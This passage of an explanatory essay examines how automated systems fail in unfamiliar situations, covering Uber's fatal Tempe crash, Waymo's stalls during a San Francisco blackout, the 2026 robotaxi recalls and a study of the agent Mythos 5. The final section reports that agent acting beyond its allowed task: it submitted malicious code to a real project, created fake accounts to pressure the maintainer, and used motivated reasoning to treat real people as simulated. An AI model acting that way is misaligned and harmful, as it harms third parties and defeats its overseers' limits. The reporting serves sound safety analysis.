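| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The woman was walking toward the car's lane the whole time. Each time the software relabeled her, it erased the record of her movement and usually treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for the software to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer steer around her.

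The software then waited one second before acting. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme maneuvers. When the delay ended, avoiding the crash would have taken harder braking than the software allowed, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Instead, the software sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB considers her distraction the probable cause of the crash and lists Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

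This was a limited kind of ontology failure. The software had a category for pedestrians but did not account for jaywalkers. The designers could have added this, because people at Uber knew about jaywalkers. Operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, and the company used motorized dummies to train for such encounters.

### Were the changing labels a usable flag?

The label "other" already signalled that none of the known categories fitted. The software assigned it 5.2 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the designers had chosen to treat unknown objects as stationary, so the label made the car less cautious.

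The changes of label could have served as another flag. Suppose the software had flagged any object whose label changed three times. It would have flagged the woman at some point between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact. Even at 2.7 seconds the car was still about 50 meters away. At 20 meters per second, with the software's maximum braking of 7 meters per second squared, the stopping distance is:

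20² / (2 × 7) = about 29 meters

Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, which raises the stopping distance to about 42 meters. The car could therefore have stopped in time if it had skipped the one-second delay.

That calculation leaves out false alarms. The NTSB doesn't report how often labels changed for harmless objects. If the car tracked 2,000 harmless objects an hour and the labels of 1 in 1,000 changed three times, it would brake unnecessarily twice an hour. Sudden braking can lead to rear-end crashes. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car, though the NTSB doesn't attribute these to false alarms. A milder response, such as slowing slightly or alerting the operator, would have made false alarms less harmful.

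Changing labels are also an imperfect sign of ontology failure. A distant cyclist might get several labels in a row because the sensors pick up little detail, which is only label uncertainty. And an unfamiliar object can get the same wrong label every time, like the airplane that a classifier confidently calls a cat.

Uber repaired its software without relying on novelty detection. The company made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. When it simulated the crash with the new software, the car identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its standard emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during autonomous driving. The braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations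 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although Volvo assumed ideal sensors. These results are good evidence that the repairs would have prevented this crash, but they provide little evidence about how the car would handle another situation its designers left out.

### When a whole fleet asks for help at once

The fallback in Tempe was a person inside the car. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis that can request help from remote staff. This arrangement failed in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of the city.

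The cars did have a concept for a traffic light without power. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they treat such an intersection as a four-way stop, but occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sent so many confirmation requests that a backlog built up, and some cars waited in the street for a reply, adding to the congestion.

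SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, people had to retrieve a car manually. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

A hypothetical example shows how a plan that works on normal days can fail this way. Suppose 1,000 cars share ten remote staff, and each request takes two minutes, so the staff can answer 300 an hour. If each car normally asks for help once every five hours, the staff receive 200 requests an hour and keep up. Then the power fails, and every car asks for help within the same hour. At the end of that hour, the staff have answered 300 requests and 700 cars are still waiting, some of which will wait more than two more hours. Each waiting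 car may also block others, giving the staff new problems to solve.

Ordinary staffing is enough only if cars run into trouble at different times, and a blackout, a flood or a new traffic rule affects them all together. But a thousand similar requests are much stronger evidence of a real change than one, and a single human decision could answer most of them. Waymo's main technical change takes a somewhat similar approach by giving the whole fleet information about regional power outages, so that cars can cross dark intersections with less hesitation.

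A car that requests help less often also gets less help when something else is wrong. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that only applied the four-way-stop rule there could do the wrong thing.

A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the blackout on March 2, 2026. Waymo apologized and described further changes, including more training for its emergency hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems. City officials complained of slow responses, including one that took almost an hour. Both sides agreed that Waymo relied too much on firefighters and police to move its cars. But the company declined to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether Waymo would cope with another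 blackout.

### The robotaxi recalls of 2026

In the United States, a company that recalls vehicles describes the defect in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Robotaxi companies filed several recalls in 2026 after their cars handled unusual situations badly. The filings are short, and the companies write them, so readers often can't tell whether a car lacked a concept, failed to perceive something it had a concept for, or perceived it and responded badly.

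Waymo's recall in May is the easiest to classify, because the car responded badly to something it had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads a car could detect that a lane might be too flooded to cross, yet slow down without stopping.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of incidents. In Phoenix in April, six cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them. In the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, seven cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the Bay Area cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a passenger in one of these cars said it behaved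 erratically near the merge, then accelerated to about 70 mph in the closed lane while nobody answered calls for help.

The June filing suggests perception errors in Phoenix and both perception errors and bad responses in the Bay Area. Waymo's remedy improved recognition of construction zones, which implies that the software already had some concept of them. It also made cars slow down when they detected they might be in one, so uncertainty now makes them more cautious, which is the opposite of Uber's rule for "other" objects.

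Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July. One of them, carrying no passengers, had driven into a fire scene that was obscured by heavy smoke and not marked off with cones. It braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed under remote guidance. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), Zoox describes the defect as a possible failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke, and the remedy as an improvement to an existing capability. That suggests a perception error, perhaps along with a bad response, rather than a missing concept. Zoox found no other event of this kind in its records. But a week earlier, the top US auto safety official had described a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). The Zoox event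 may therefore be part of an industry-wide pattern, even though it looks isolated in the company's own records.

Waymo filed two more recalls in November, covering 4,488 vehicles. One again concerned closed freeway lanes. Citing the filing, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were in eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Nobody was hurt. California banned the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide while it worked on a permanent remedy. These incidents came months after every affected car had received the June update. They could be new perception errors or new bad responses, but an entirely missing concept seems unlikely after an update meant to improve recognition of construction zones.

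The other November recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. The car evidently had a concept of an officer's signals, since it had followed them. It is more likely that the car stopped treating the instruction as valid once the officer was out of sight. If so, the failure resembles the one in Tempe, where software lost information it had already gathered.

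The best candidate for a missing concept is an incident that preceded the California ban. Police sometimes slow freeway traffic by weaving a patrol car across all the lanes with its lights on. A Waymo car tried to overtake one of these rolling roadblocks, briefly using the shoulder. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by the maneuver at first but staying behind the police anyway. The public accounts don't show whether the software lacked a concept of police holding back traffic and treated the patrol car as a slow vehicle to pass, or recognized the police and chose badly.

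Adding a concept or improving its detection may not be enough. NHTSA is also investigating whether an earlier Waymo update failed to stop the company's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo deployed the update.

### An agent that continues after learning the facts

Language-model agents provide a clearer case of a system that has the relevant information and still acts badly. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. It found that in ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting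 the code.

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were simulated characters in the exercise. An obvious explanation is that it misunderstood the situation and would have stopped had it known that the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a replay in which the institute tested this explanation. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, simulating the responses to its actions. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

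With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But the additions made no difference to its attack rate when it resumed the task. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. When a section was added that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people.

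Mythos 5 did often state that the maintainer was simulated, but its reasons were poor. For example, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found favored the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, though they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect. Anthropic investigated similar incidents involving its models and also found biased reasoning, along with a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task.

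Everything in the replay really was simulated, so a model that suspected this might have continued because it expected no real harm. The researchers excluded GPT-6 Astra from this experiment for that reason, but they think their main findings about Mythos 5 hold. In a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

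Therefore, not every failure in an unusual situation comes from misreading it. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about the maintainer when someone asked, but during the task it neither stopped nor asked for help. A developer who tested it only with direct questions would have concluded that it could recognize the problem but missed that it didn't act on it. Better detection would not fix this if training also gives the model an incentive not to flag problems.
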